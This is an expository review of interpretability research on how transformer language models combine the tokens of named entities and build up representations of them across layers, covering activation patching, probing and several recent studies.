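# How Language Models Build Representations of Named Entities Across Their Layers

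## Background: what happens to a name inside a transformer

A language model is a neural network that takes text and estimates which piece of text comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. Much of the text they process concerns particular people, places, organisations and works, which researchers call entities. A mention is a stretch of text that names an entity. An entity can have many mentions, such as "Angela Merkel", "Merkel" and "Frau Merkel". The same mention can also fit several entities. For example, "Paris" is the name of a city in France, a city in Texas and a prince of Troy.

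Given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a capable model continues with "German". *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses this prompt as its running example, and this section uses it too. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to supply it from its parameters, the numbers set during training. To do that, it first has to identify a particular person from a few fragments of text.

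### From text to vectors

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common names are often only one or two tokens, while rarer ones are broken into more pieces. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the example of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". None of these tokens identifies the sprinter, and "Men" is also an unrelated English word.

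The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers), with hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. The lookup depends only on the token, so "Angela" starts with the same embedding in "Angela Merkel" and "Angela Davis", and the layers have to add whatever distinguishes the two women.

From this point on the model keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer adds to it:

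$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The new vector equals the old vector plus the attention output plus the MLP output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier blocks have added. What layer 2 adds therefore stays in the stream until a later block cancels it, and layer 20 can use it even if the layers in between did not.

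The formula is slightly simplified. In most models, each block works on a rescaled copy of the stream, and *Weight Patching* (2026) includes this normalisation step in its version of the update. The effect of an addition therefore depends partly on the size of everything else in the vector. Some models, including GPT-J, also compute the attention and MLP blocks in parallel rather than in sequence, but their outputs still add up in the same way.

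Models differ in how many layers they have, and some papers number the layers from zero while others start from one. The version of GPT-2 that Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied has 48 layers, LLaMA 3.1 8B has 32 and Qwen3 8B has 36. Eight layers are a quarter of LLaMA's total but a sixth of GPT-2's, so comparing models requires expressing depth as a fraction of the total number of layers.

### Attention and the last mention token

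Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information from one position to another. An attention block consists of several heads, which run in parallel and add up their results. Leaving out the layer index, with $x_c$ as the input to the block at position $c$, we can write:

$$a_i = \sum_{h} \sum_{c \le i} A^{h}_{ic}\, W^{h} x_c$$

The weight $A^{h}_{ic}$ sets how much head $h$ takes from position $c$ when it updates position $i$, and the matrix $W^{h}$ determines what information the head takes and in what form it delivers that information. The condition $c \le i$, which defines decoder-only models such as GPT, Llama and Qwen, means that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

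Because of this restriction, the model has processed only "The mother tongue of Angela" at the position of "Angela", and the next word could just as well be "Lansbury" as "Merkel". The whole name is available only at "Merkel", or at the surname's final token if the tokenizer splits it. This position is called the last mention token, and researchers usually look there for information the model has computed about the entity.

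Geva, Bastings and colleagues tested the choice of the last mention token in GPT-2, a model from 2019. They restricted attention so that the final position of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, could attend to only one token of the name. The model usually kept its original prediction when that token was the last one in the name; otherwise, the probability of its original answer typically fell by 50 to 100 percent. More recently, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) also used the final token of the name when recording neuron activity in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*.

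This convention has limits. If the question follows the name, as in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", some of the processing can happen at later positions, as Hochman and colleagues note from earlier studies. If the question precedes the name, the vector at "Merkel" may already contain some trace of "mother tongue", and an experimenter who wants to study only the representation of the person has to separate it from that of the question. Yona and colleagues deal with this by varying the question while keeping the name fixed ("The origin of Donald Trump", "The role of Donald Trump") and looking for activity that stays the same.

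### MLP blocks and neurons

The MLP block works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically about four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and its output is a sum over them:

$$m = \sum_{j} \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

In this formula, $x$ is the vector that enters the block, and each neuron $j$ has a detecting vector $k_j$ and a writing vector $v_j$. The detecting vector determines which pattern the neuron responds to, since the product $k_j \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points in roughly the direction of $k_j$. The function $\sigma$ turns that product into the neuron's activation. In the simplest case it replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron stays off unless its pattern is present. The block then multiplies $v_j$ by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A neuron for Angela Merkel, if there were such a thing, would have a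 detecting vector that matches the stream at the end of her name and a writing vector from which later layers could derive "German", "chancellor" and "physicist".

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed this picture in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, where they call the two vectors a key and a value. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the training passages that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, one neuron responded to text that ended in a time range, and another to text about television shows. But they found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so even in this small model we can't assume that each neuron stands for one thing.

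Newer models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 use gated MLP blocks, which complicate the definition slightly. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that each neuron in these blocks has two detecting vectors and one writing vector. The neuron's activation is the product of two terms, one for each detecting vector, and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The same neuron can therefore add its writing vector to the stream in one context and subtract it in another, so "on" and "off" describe it poorly. For most purposes, one can still speak of a detecting side and a writing side.

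After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position of the prompt (here "is") to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "German" gets the highest probability. Merkel's name ends one position earlier, so in some layer an attention head must have moved information about her to the position of "is".

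### Probing, ablation and activation patching

Three kinds of experiment supply most of the evidence about what happens in between.

Probing means training a simple classifier to predict a label from a model's internal vectors. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the term in this sense. For example, one could collect the vectors at the last mention token for a few thousand names, label each name as a politician or not, and train a classifier on them. If the classifier does well on names outside its training set, the vectors contain information about whether a name belongs to a politician, in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

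Ablation, or knockout, means removing or altering a component's output and measuring how the prediction changes. The crudest version replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special significance as an activation value in the network.

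Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the vector from another run. An experimenter can run the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", save the vector at "Gates" after some layer, and substitute it for the vector at "Merkel" in the original prompt about Angela Merkel. If the answer changes from "German" to "English", the vector carries whatever information distinguishes the two people for this question. The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda explain that swapping Merkel for Joe Biden in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" finds components that respond differently to the two politicians but misses those that only help establish that the answer should be a country.

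### Present, necessary, sufficient

A successful probe shows that information is present at a layer. That layer or an earlier one may have computed it, and the rest of the network may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) criticises researchers for often reporting such evidence in causal language. It recommends matching each claim to the type of evidence behind it. Under this rule, a correlation supports a claim about what one can decode, and only an intervention supports a claim about what changes the output.

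Interventions can test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for an answer. It is necessary if the answer fails without it, and sufficient if supplying it restores the answer in a run that would otherwise get it wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda connect these tests to the two directions of patching. Putting the Gates vector into the Merkel run tests whether the Merkel vector was necessary for "German", and putting the Merkel vector into the Gates run tests whether it is sufficient.

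Showing that a component is necessary for an answer does not show that it is sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose a late component produces "German" only when two earlier components, A and B, both work correctly. Corrupting either one destroys the answer, so both are necessary, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not recover the answer, because B is still corrupted. Now suppose the late component requires only one of the two. Corrupting A alone has no effect, because B still works, and restoring either one in a corrupted run recovers the answer. A researcher who corrupted only one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither A nor B matters.

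Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is sufficient to restore the answer, but that output already includes the head's contribution, so the neuron didn't produce the answer alone. Similarly, a vector taken from the end of Merkel's name a third of the way through a model includes the results of every layer below.

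Strictly, any such result also holds only for the prompts in the experiment. As Joshi and colleagues point out, an intervention that changes the output under those conditions does not show that researchers have found *the* mechanism.

### Gradual or localised?

Yona and colleagues ask whether a model builds up an entity's meaning gradually across many layers or retrieves it through localised access points. This is a natural way to put the issue, but it runs together three questions:

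- Does the work take few layers or many?
- Does it use few neurons or many?
- Is there one route to the answer, or are there several?

A process can be confined to one layer and still be spread across many neurons. Suppose a single layer does everything that Merkel's name requires, but does it through three thousand neurons that each add a small part of the result. No single neuron could then be called Merkel's, and ablating any one of them would change almost nothing. This is plausible, because in the model that Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every individual neuron.

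A model could also have the opposite arrangement, with few neurons spread across many layers, such as a chain of ten neurons in ten successive layers, each dependent on the one before. Either model might also contain a second set of components that can produce "German", whether or not that set contributes in an ordinary run.

For this reason, two findings from 2026 may conflict less than they appear to. Yona and colleagues report single early-layer neurons, or entity cells, that each control recall about one entity. Hochman and colleagues report that most facts require several layers and can be reached by more than one path.

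Superposition and redundancy make the questions hard to settle by experiment. Superposition means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons, so features overlap and a single neuron can take part in many of them. Redundancy means that several components or routes can each supply the same information.

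## How the tokens of a name are joined

When a tokenizer splits a name, the model receives several embeddings that contain little information about each other. Before any layer can supply facts about Pietro Mennea, earlier layers have to combine "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" into a vector that represents the whole name. Researchers call this step detokenization because it reverses the tokenizer's split. Ordinary words that get split, such as "unhappiness", need it too, and most of the evidence comes from ordinary words. This is a limitation because a name, unlike most words, has to identify one particular person or place.

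### Early layers work mostly on nearby text

Some of the first evidence about where this happens came from deliberately damaging models. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, except when the first layer was deleted, which made their predictions far worse.

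From this and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that models work in four stages. The first is detokenization. In the second, the model builds features of the text's meaning, and in the third, many components jointly turn those features into a prediction. The last stage removes leftover features that would add noise to the prediction. As evidence for the first stage, they showed that early layers direct more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers do.

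This evidence is indirect. Deleting the first layer might be disastrous only because later layers have never received raw embeddings, and Lad and colleagues treat that layer as an extension of the embedding table. They also warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that some kinds of token, such as those involved in recalling facts, are probably processed differently.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested more directly how much early layers depend on nearby text, as part of a series on how models recall facts. If these layers used only nearby text, removing everything more than a few tokens back would not change their vectors. The team ran a model twice on each of a set of passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, once with the full passage and once with only the most recent tokens. It then compared the two residual stream vectors at the same token,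 after subtracting the average vector so that what all tokens share would not inflate the similarity.

With five tokens of context, the two vectors were much more similar in early layers than in later ones, and their similarity declined gradually over roughly the first ten layers. But it never reached 1, and even with ten tokens of context the vectors usually differed clearly. Some information from further back therefore enters almost immediately, and the team calls this pattern a "soft specialisation".

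Early layers do add information about neighbouring tokens. When the team also cut the context down to the current token alone, the vectors became far less similar, even after the first layer. The team ran this check because each layer changes the stream only a little, so early vectors might have been similar regardless of context.

The effect also varied with the type of token. Tokens made of letters, other than very common words, hardly depended on distant text in the early layers. This group includes most tokens in names. Punctuation and words like "the" depended on distant text more. The team guessed that the model has to join word fragments before it can do much else with them, which isn't necessary for a comma. In the same series, the team noticed that putting "Mr" in front of "Michael Jordan" made little difference to the early-layer vectors at the end of the name.

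### The fragments fade and the word appears

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict, from the vector at one position, the token there and the tokens up to three places earlier. At the last token of a multi-token name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for the preceding tokens and for the last token itself. This is the opposite of what one might expect if the last token accumulated a record of the tokens before it. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names, and at single-token names the probes could still predict the previous token almost perfectly.

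The same thing happened in names from Wikipedia articles and in ordinary multi-token words. Feucht and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the model overwrites the fragments with a representation of the whole. However, the result shows only that a linear probe can no longer read the fragments, and the information could survive in another form.

They then tried to use the effect in reverse, to discover which token sequences a model treats as units. At each position in a sequence, they measured how far the probability that the probes gave to the correct token fell between layer 1 and layer 9. The erasure score of a sequence of $n$ tokens combines these drops:

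$$\psi = \frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{inside}} - D_{\text{before}}}{2n+1}$$

Here $D_{\text{last}}$ is the drop for the last token at its own position. The other two terms add up the drops for the tokens one and two places before each position. $D_{\text{inside}}$ covers the tokens inside the sequence, and $D_{\text{before}}$ covers those before it. A sequence scores highly if the drops are large for its own tokens and small for the tokens before it. Applied to 500 Wikipedia articles, the method extracted about 1,800 sequences from Llama-2-7b, and 44.9 percent of them were multi-token words or names. But these made up less than 2 percent of the multi-token words and names in the articles, and for Llama-3-8b only 5 percent of the extracted sequences were words or names. So although erasure is a clear tendency on average, it is an unreliable sign of whether a model has joined the tokens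 of a particular name.

To find what replaces the fragments, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, split words that normally have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces like "ca" and "ts". They compared the vector at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. About halfway through Llama2-7B, the nearest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80 percent of cases. When they introduced typos instead, the model still recovered the correctly spelled word about 40 percent of the time.

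Words that always take several tokens have no single embedding to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues tested these words by inserting the vector from the last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, then checking whether the model wrote the whole original word. This worked for 64 percent of words when the vector came from about a fifth of the way through the model. It failed at every layer for 22.6 percent of words. Researchers have since recovered whole names from single vectors in similar ways.

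These experiments suggested that the model joins the tokens of a split word in two steps. First, in layers 1 and 2, the last token attends unusually strongly to the token before it, which it largely ignores in later layers. Then the MLP blocks add vectors that resemble the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed only those additions, from about 5 percent of the layers, the share of words they could recover fell from 85 to 18 percent. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs made almost no difference.

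Kaplan and colleagues repeated this with country names, also split artificially, in the prompt "The capital of … is". Accuracy fell from 88 to 41 percent, while random removals lowered it to 74 percent. They concluded that the MLP blocks contain an "inner lexicon", larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary, from which the model retrieves words. The country experiment also shows that the model recalls facts less accurately when it fails to join a name's tokens, though part of the drop evidently came from disturbing the MLP blocks at all.

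### Attention supplies the first token, the MLP combines it with the second

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process to particular components. Like the earlier experiments, theirs use words with a token of their own, which they split artificially. The model's vector for the intact word then provides a standard for judging whether it has put the pieces back together. They call the measure canonicity:

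$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(x_{\text{split}},\, x_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

Here $x_{\text{split}}$ is the residual stream at the last piece of the split word, $x_{\text{whole}}$ is the residual stream at the intact word, and both come from the second-to-last layer. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Canonicity depends heavily on where the split falls. After "ad|vanced", Llama2-7B predicts almost the same continuations as after the intact "advanced". After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the final "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Across all the words, the top prediction matched that of the intact word in 78 percent of cases for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and in 24 percent for the fifth with the lowest.

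To separate the contribution of attention from that of the MLP, Busigin and Pinter built thousands of pairs of split words that share one token, where the model joins one word successfully but not the other. For example, "po|or" and "err|or" share their last token, but canonicity is 0.91 for "po|or" and only 0.48 for "err|or". Both runs start with the same embedding at the position of "or", so any difference there must come from the first token, whose information can reach that position only through attention. "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51) share their first token, so attention can carry nearly the same information from it, and the difference must come from how the model processes the second token.

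The experiment on "po|or" and "err|or" is an example of activation patching:

1. Run the model on "po|or" and save the output of one attention block at the position of "or".
2. Run the model on "err|or", but replace the output of the same block at "or" with the saved vector.
3. Let the run finish and compare its final vector at "or" with the model's vector for the intact word "poor".

If the patch has done its job, a model whose input is "err|or" ends up with a representation of "poor". Busigin and Pinter report the result as the share of the gap that the patch closes:

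$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{failed}}}{s_{\text{successful}} - s_{\text{failed}}}$$

Each $s$ is the similarity to the intact "poor" in one of three runs: the patched run, the ordinary "err|or" run and the ordinary "po|or" run. Averaged over the pairs of this type, the values were 0.69, 0.44 and 0.91 respectively, so the patch closed 53 percent of the gap. The effect came from patching the attention block in layer 1, the second of Llama2-7B's 32 layers (Busigin and Pinter count from zero). Patching anything before it had no effect, and patching any other single component had a smaller effect.

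The patch also made the model's next prediction more like the one it makes for the intact word. The top predictions matched in 27.6 percent of cases, up from 3.5 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for a patch from an unrelated word. Early attention also carries information between separate words, but when Busigin and Pinter tried the same patch on pairs like "the cat" and "a cat", it closed only 6.2 percent of a comparable gap, compared with 50.8 percent for split words.

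In pairs like "fo|lder" and "fo|od", the result was reversed. Patching the layer 1 attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, while patching the output of the MLP block in the same layer closed 53 percent. This is consistent with attention bringing information about the first token to the position of the second and the MLP combining the two. But as in the "Nobel Peace" example, the patched output already includes attention's contribution, and the patch doesn't show how the MLP combines the tokens or whether it uses one neuron or thousands. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had already shown that individual early neurons can respond to many unrelated word pairs, so an MLP block doesn't need a separate neuron for each word.

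Busigin and Pinter also patched individual attention heads. Patching head 27 alone closed 17 percent of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7 percent. Patching all three closed 39 percent, clearly more than the two separate effects combined. The effect came from the content that these heads copied from the first token, since patching their attention patterns changed almost nothing. Their outputs were only very slightly aligned with the intact word's embedding, with an average cosine of 0.053. At this stage the stream at "or" contains only a little information about which word is forming, and the MLP has to supply the rest.

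When Busigin and Pinter removed the layer 1 MLP output, canonicity in successful runs fell from 0.95 to 0.78. When they multiplied that output by factors between 0 and 4, canonicity rose smoothly up to the normal strength (a factor of 1) and declined beyond it, with no threshold. They take this to rule out the idea that the MLP looks up a stored word, as in the inner lexicon that Kaplan and colleagues proposed.

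The experiment does not establish that conclusion, because the scaling takes place after the neurons have produced their output. Even if one neuron detected "po" followed by "or" and wrote a stored vector for "poor", multiplying that vector by 0.5 would add half of it to the stream, and similarity to "poor" could still change smoothly. Distinguishing a lookup from a gradual computation would require varying the input to the MLP block and checking whether its output jumps. The smooth curve does show that the later layers tolerate a partial result.

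### Longer words and other models

Names often have more than two tokens. Busigin and Pinter therefore also split words into as many as six pieces, in pairs such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion", where only the first piece differs. This time they patched the entire residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which the patch closed 80 percent of the gap. In Llama2-7B that was layer 2 for words of two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. Going from two pieces to three thus added three layers, while going from three to six added only one.

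The middle pieces help carry information from the first piece to the last. Busigin and Pinter showed this by corrupting the middle positions in successful runs. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, and these layers were about one deeper for each successive piece. Corrupting all the middle positions of a five-piece word at once lowered canonicity by 21 percent, 1.6 times the sum of the separate effects. The middle positions must therefore be partly redundant, since each can make up for some of the loss of another. The previous section described the same problem with single knockouts on a larger scale.

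*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) searched for representations of parts of words and found that models tended to form the beginnings of a word, one after another, before the full word. With a name like "Piet|ro|Men|nea", models might similarly form "Pietro" before the full name, though neither experiment tested that.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they examined, which range from 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The number of layers these steps took depended on how the model encodes word order. Models with learned absolute positions add a separate learned vector for each position in the text, and they took 5 to 10 layers to join split words. Models with rotary encoding instead rotate the vectors that attention compares, so that a match depends on the distance between two tokens, and they took 1 to 5 layers. BLOOM, which uses a third method that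 weakens attention with distance, fell in between.

For seven of the models, the table gives the layer at which patching closes 80 percent of the gap. The layer percentages are the layer number divided by the model's total number of layers.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers | Two-piece words | Four-piece words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 1 (4%) | 5 (18%) |
| Llama2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 (6%) | 5 (16%) |
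| Pythia-1B | rotary | 16 | 3 (19%) | 6 (38%) |
| BLOOM-7B1 | distance penalty | 30 | 5 (17%) | 17 (57%) |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 5 (21%) | 11 (46%) |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | 7 (15%) | 17 (35%) |
| OPT-6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | 10 (31%) | 14 (44%) |

The two main groups don't overlap in the number of layers the process takes, but they do overlap in the fraction of the model it occupies, because Pythia-1B has only 16 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48. So position encoding seems to affect the number of layers, but it isn't enough on its own to predict the fraction.

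Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative positions can pick out the previous token in one step, while a model with absolute positions first has to identify it. They haven't tested this explanation. The most informative comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share a tokenizer and training corpus but differ in position encoding, though GPT-J is also more than four times larger. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use rotary encoding, so the short process is more relevant to most recent work on entities.

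If the important steps happen this early, it should be possible to predict from the early vectors whether joining will succeed. Busigin and Pinter took the average layer 2 vector of Llama2-7B for successful splits, subtracted the average for failed ones, and scored new words by how far their vectors pointed in the resulting direction. For isolated words, this probe ranked a random success above a random failure 94 percent of the time. A probe trained on words in Wikipedia sentences reached 97 percent, and the probe for isolated words reached 91 percent when applied to words in sentences. These figures somewhat overstate how well the probes work, because Busigin and Pinter used only the best and worst fifths of the splits.

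### Why names may differ

Busigin and Pinter tested only words that also exist as a single token, because they needed an intact version to compare with the split one. This excluded all words and names that always take several tokens. They acknowledge that joining arguably matters most for these, and that they can't say whether the same mechanism applies to them.

Joining the tokens of a name probably differs in some ways from rejoining a split word. A tokenizer normally gives "poor" a single token, so "po|or" will rarely have appeared in training. The pieces of Mennea's name appeared in the same order nearly every time his name came up, so the model could have learned that combination specifically. For a split word, attention heads in Llama2-7B also add a small component in the direction of the intact word's embedding, but "Pietro Mennea" has no such embedding. In "Angela Merkel", the first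 name is meaningful by itself, so the model has to combine a common first name with a surname rather than repair a broken word.

Canonicity also measures agreement with one particular vector, so a model could represent a split word adequately in some other way and still get a lower score. The study by Feucht and colleagues includes real multi-token names, but it shows when information about the individual tokens fades and provides little evidence about what replaces it.

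### Does joining really finish early?

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) argue in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* that models spread the composition of meaning across all their layers, which seems to contradict all this. Their method, Constituent-Aware Pooling, merges the vectors of all the tokens in a word or phrase into one vector at a chosen layer, and the model then continues with the shortened sequence. If the model already treats the word or phrase as a unit at that layer, merging its tokens should do little harm.

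They tried this on eight models, from GPT-2 to Llama3-8B. In one task, the model had to name the thing a dictionary definition describes, and they counted only questions it had answered correctly without pooling. The table shows the accuracy lost on this task, in percent, when they pooled the tokens of each word, either by averaging the vectors or by keeping only the last one.

| Model | Average, 1% depth | Average, 25% depth | Average, 75% depth | Last token, 25% depth | Last token, 75% depth |
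|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 19.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen-3B | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 17.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 94.6 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 88.5 | 62.7 |

Aljaafari and colleagues attribute the losses to how models learn. Training rewards only the final prediction, and tokenizers leave little overlap between neighbouring tokens, so training favours keeping tokens separate for as long as possible before combining them.

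The averaging results fit early joining better than this explanation suggests. In every model but Gemma-2B, of the four tested, averaging does much less damage by a quarter of the way through the layers, which is about where the experiments on split words would place the change. In a control experiment, Aljaafari and colleagues grouped tokens at random at a quarter of the depth. Accuracy in fine-tuned GPT2-large was 37.0 percent, compared with 92.3 percent when they grouped tokens by word. They cite this to show that the damage isn't just a side effect of unfamiliar input. The result also supports early joining, because it means that tokens of the same word are far more interchangeable at that depth than tokens of different words.

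The last-token results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a word's last token already contains everything later layers need, because discarding the other tokens destroyed nearly all of Llama3-8B's correct answers. But pooling shortened the model's input by only about 10 percent on average in this task, so the size of the loss suggests that the intervention also disrupts something other than how words compose. For example, shortening the sequence partway through changes the distances between tokens, and Aljaafari and colleagues accept that this may contribute to the losses.

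The two studies also measure different things. Busigin and Pinter test whether a representation of the whole word has formed at its last token. Aljaafari and colleagues test whether the model still needs the separate tokens after that point. A model could pass the first test and fail the second if it formed the word by layer 2 but still drew on the fragments in layer 20, since their vectors remain available to attention. The tasks differ as well. Naming the animal that a definition describes requires combining the meanings of a dozen words, which may well take many layers even if each word is complete after a few.

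The attention experiment by Geva and colleagues in GPT-2, where access to the last token of the name was usually enough, is the more relevant comparison for names. Aljaafari and colleagues also accept that the last token can effectively stand in for a named entity, though this approach fails in their tasks.

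## Reading an entity's identity from each layer

After a model has combined the tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", the vector at the last token depends on the whole name but may not yet identify the sprinter. Unlike the split words in the previous section, his name has no single-token version to compare the vector with, so researchers need another way to find out what the vector represents at a given layer.

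A probe can only choose among the labels in its training data, so it is poorly suited to naming one person out of thousands. The logit lens, another common method, applies the model's final scoring step to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Its results are hard to interpret in early layers. They also show candidates for the next token, which might be "said" after "Angela Merkel", rather than information about who she is.

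### Descriptions in the model's own words

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, avoided both problems by having the model describe the vector in ordinary language. They ran the model on the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" and saved the vector at "Wales" after a certain layer. They then ran the model on a second prompt, which listed three other entities, each with a short description, and ended with a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's vector at the same layer with the saved one. The model continued the list by describing whatever the vector represented.

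The table shows the results for Vicuna 13B, a chat model from 2023 with 40 layers.

| Layer | Depth | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3–5% | "Country in the United Kingdom" |
| 3 | 8% | "Country in Europe" |
| 4 | 10% | "Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort" |
| 5 | 13% | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King)" |
| 6 | 15% | "Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997), the first wife of Prince Charles" |

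At first the model's description covers only Wales, which the last token alone can supply. By layer 4 the description reflects "Princess of", and by layer 6 it also reflects "Diana", so the last token's representation incorporates the phrase from back to front. Ghandeharioun and colleagues saw this pattern in most names. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", for example, the model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. This fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that information from the first piece of a long word takes more layers to reach the last piece.

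The vector itself may not have contained all the information in these descriptions. After the patch, it still passes through the remaining layers (34 of them in the last row), which can add facts such as Diana's dates. But those layers can't get the words "Diana" or "Princess" from the second prompt, which contains neither. They could have produced "Diana" from "Princess of Wales", yet at layer 5 the model described only the title. The example therefore shows fairly well when enough of the name has reached the last token to identify her, but it shows little about when the model recalls facts about her.

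Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities from PopQA, a set of factual questions. They scored each description by how much wording it shared with a short Wikipedia description. Scores rose over the first five layers, then slowly declined. They were much lower for the obscure entities.

The decline is weak evidence that identity fades after layer 5. When the patch happens at a later layer, the tokens the model writes afterwards can still attend to the placeholder's original vectors in the layers below, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that this interferes with the description. A low score can also reflect the describing model's limited ability. Scores generally improved when the larger Vicuna 13B described Vicuna 7B's vectors in place of Vicuna 7B itself.

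### Writing the name back out

A description can be partly right, which makes it hard to score. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) used a stricter test, which checked whether the model could write out an entity's exact name from the vector at the last token of its mention.

To get the model to do this, they trained a task vector, which works like an instruction to write the name, although it corresponds to no actual words. They trained a separate one for each layer $\ell$:

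$$\theta_\ell = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{e} \log P\left(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid x_e^{\ell},\, \theta\right)$$

Here $x_e^{\ell}$ is the vector at the last token of mention $e$ after layer $\ell$, and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of the mention. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the correct names as probable as possible, while the model's parameters stay fixed. Morand and colleagues then fed $x_e^{\ell}$ and $\theta_\ell$ into the bottom of the model in place of token embeddings. They ran one version of the test with only these two vectors as input and another with the original sentence before them, so the model could copy the name from it.

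The names came from CoNLL-2003, a collection of news sentences in which annotators had marked every name. In the test set, the median name had three tokens and 87 percent had at least two. The models were six sizes of Pythia and three versions of Phi, all small by current standards.

Phi-2 wrote 64 percent of names exactly when given only the vector from layer 20 of 32, and 93 percent when the sentence was also available. Morand and colleagues conclude that models don't generally store a whole name at its last token, although researchers often assume they do. When the name is still in the context, the model can copy it from there.

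The 64 percent also includes some guesswork. Phi-2 wrote 33 percent of names correctly from the last token's embedding, which contains no information about the tokens before it. Single-token names account for only part of that 33 percent, so the model must have completed some longer names from their endings. The layers up to the middle of the model roughly doubled the success rate.

As a control, Morand and colleagues trained new task vectors for random three-token sequences, each ending at the end of a word. Phi-2 reproduced 9 percent of them without context and at most 19 percent with it. The second figure is surprisingly low, since the model only had to find a token in the sentence and copy it along with the two before it. Names are apparently easier to copy because the model has already identified where they begin. *ToMMeR* (2025) supports this with a small detector that uses Llama-3.2-1B's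 vectors to identify which stretches of text are mentions. The signal for this appears in very early layers and changes little in the middle ones.

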